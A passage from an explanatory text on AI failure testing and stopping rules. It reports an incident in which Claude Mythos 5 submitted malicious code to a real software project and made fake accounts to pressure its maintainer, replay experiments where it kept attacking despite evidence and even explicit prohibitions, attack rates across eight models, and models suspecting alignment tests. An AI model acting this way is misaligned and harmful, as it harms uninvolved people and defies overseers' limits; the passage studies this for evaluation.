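A team can also find a severe failure first and then measure how far it extends. AISI did this after an incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of models' hacking ability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The test had deliberately allowed internet access, with the model's cyber safeguards off. AISI (2026) reported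 that the attack caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

One transcript could not show why the model attacked. Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated, so it might have stopped if it had known they were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in October by replaying the incident without internet access. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was using just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue while another program faked the results of its actions.

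After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. In the terms used for the homework helper, the failure region covered the whole range of evidence they tried, and the behaviour changed sharply only with the explicit prohibition. If they had stopped at the original transcript, they might have wrongly concluded that making it clearer that the targets were real would fix the problem.

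Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios with the same kind of temptation and tested eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1% of runs. So the failure extended well beyond one software project, and to more than one company's models.

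The low rates may not hold in other settings. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack where doing so is easier. The newer Claude models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, which may be why they behaved better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on a real network. All these rates come from scenarios modelled on a known incident, so they don't measure how often the models attack anyone in ordinary use.

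Anthropic took a different second step after it found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which turned up three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare in those records, provided the scan missed few of them. Only experiments that vary the conditions, like AISI's, can show what would make such incidents more common.

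### Matching the search to its purpose

The purpose of testing should also determine when to stop. A search for one counterexample can stop once people have confirmed a failure, but stopping that early would make an estimate of the failure rate unreliable. When comparing models, a team should fix the number of tests in advance. If it checks after every test and stops once the difference looks significant, it will too often report a difference that is due to chance.

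| Purpose | What to search for | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Refute a claim that the model never fails | Any input at or above the threshold | At the first failure that people confirm |
| Learn how bad a failure can get | The highest failure score, for example with EI | When the highest EI is negligible, or a confirmed failure reaches the top of the scale |
| Repair the model | The failure region, piece by piece | When the map predicts the results of fresh tests well enough; after the repair, test new inputs from each piece |
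| Estimate the risk in deployment | The failure rate under the expected use, with a separate estimate for rare, grave failures | When the margin of error is small enough for the decision |
| Compare models | The difference in failure rates on the same inputs | After a number of tests fixed in advance, large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters |
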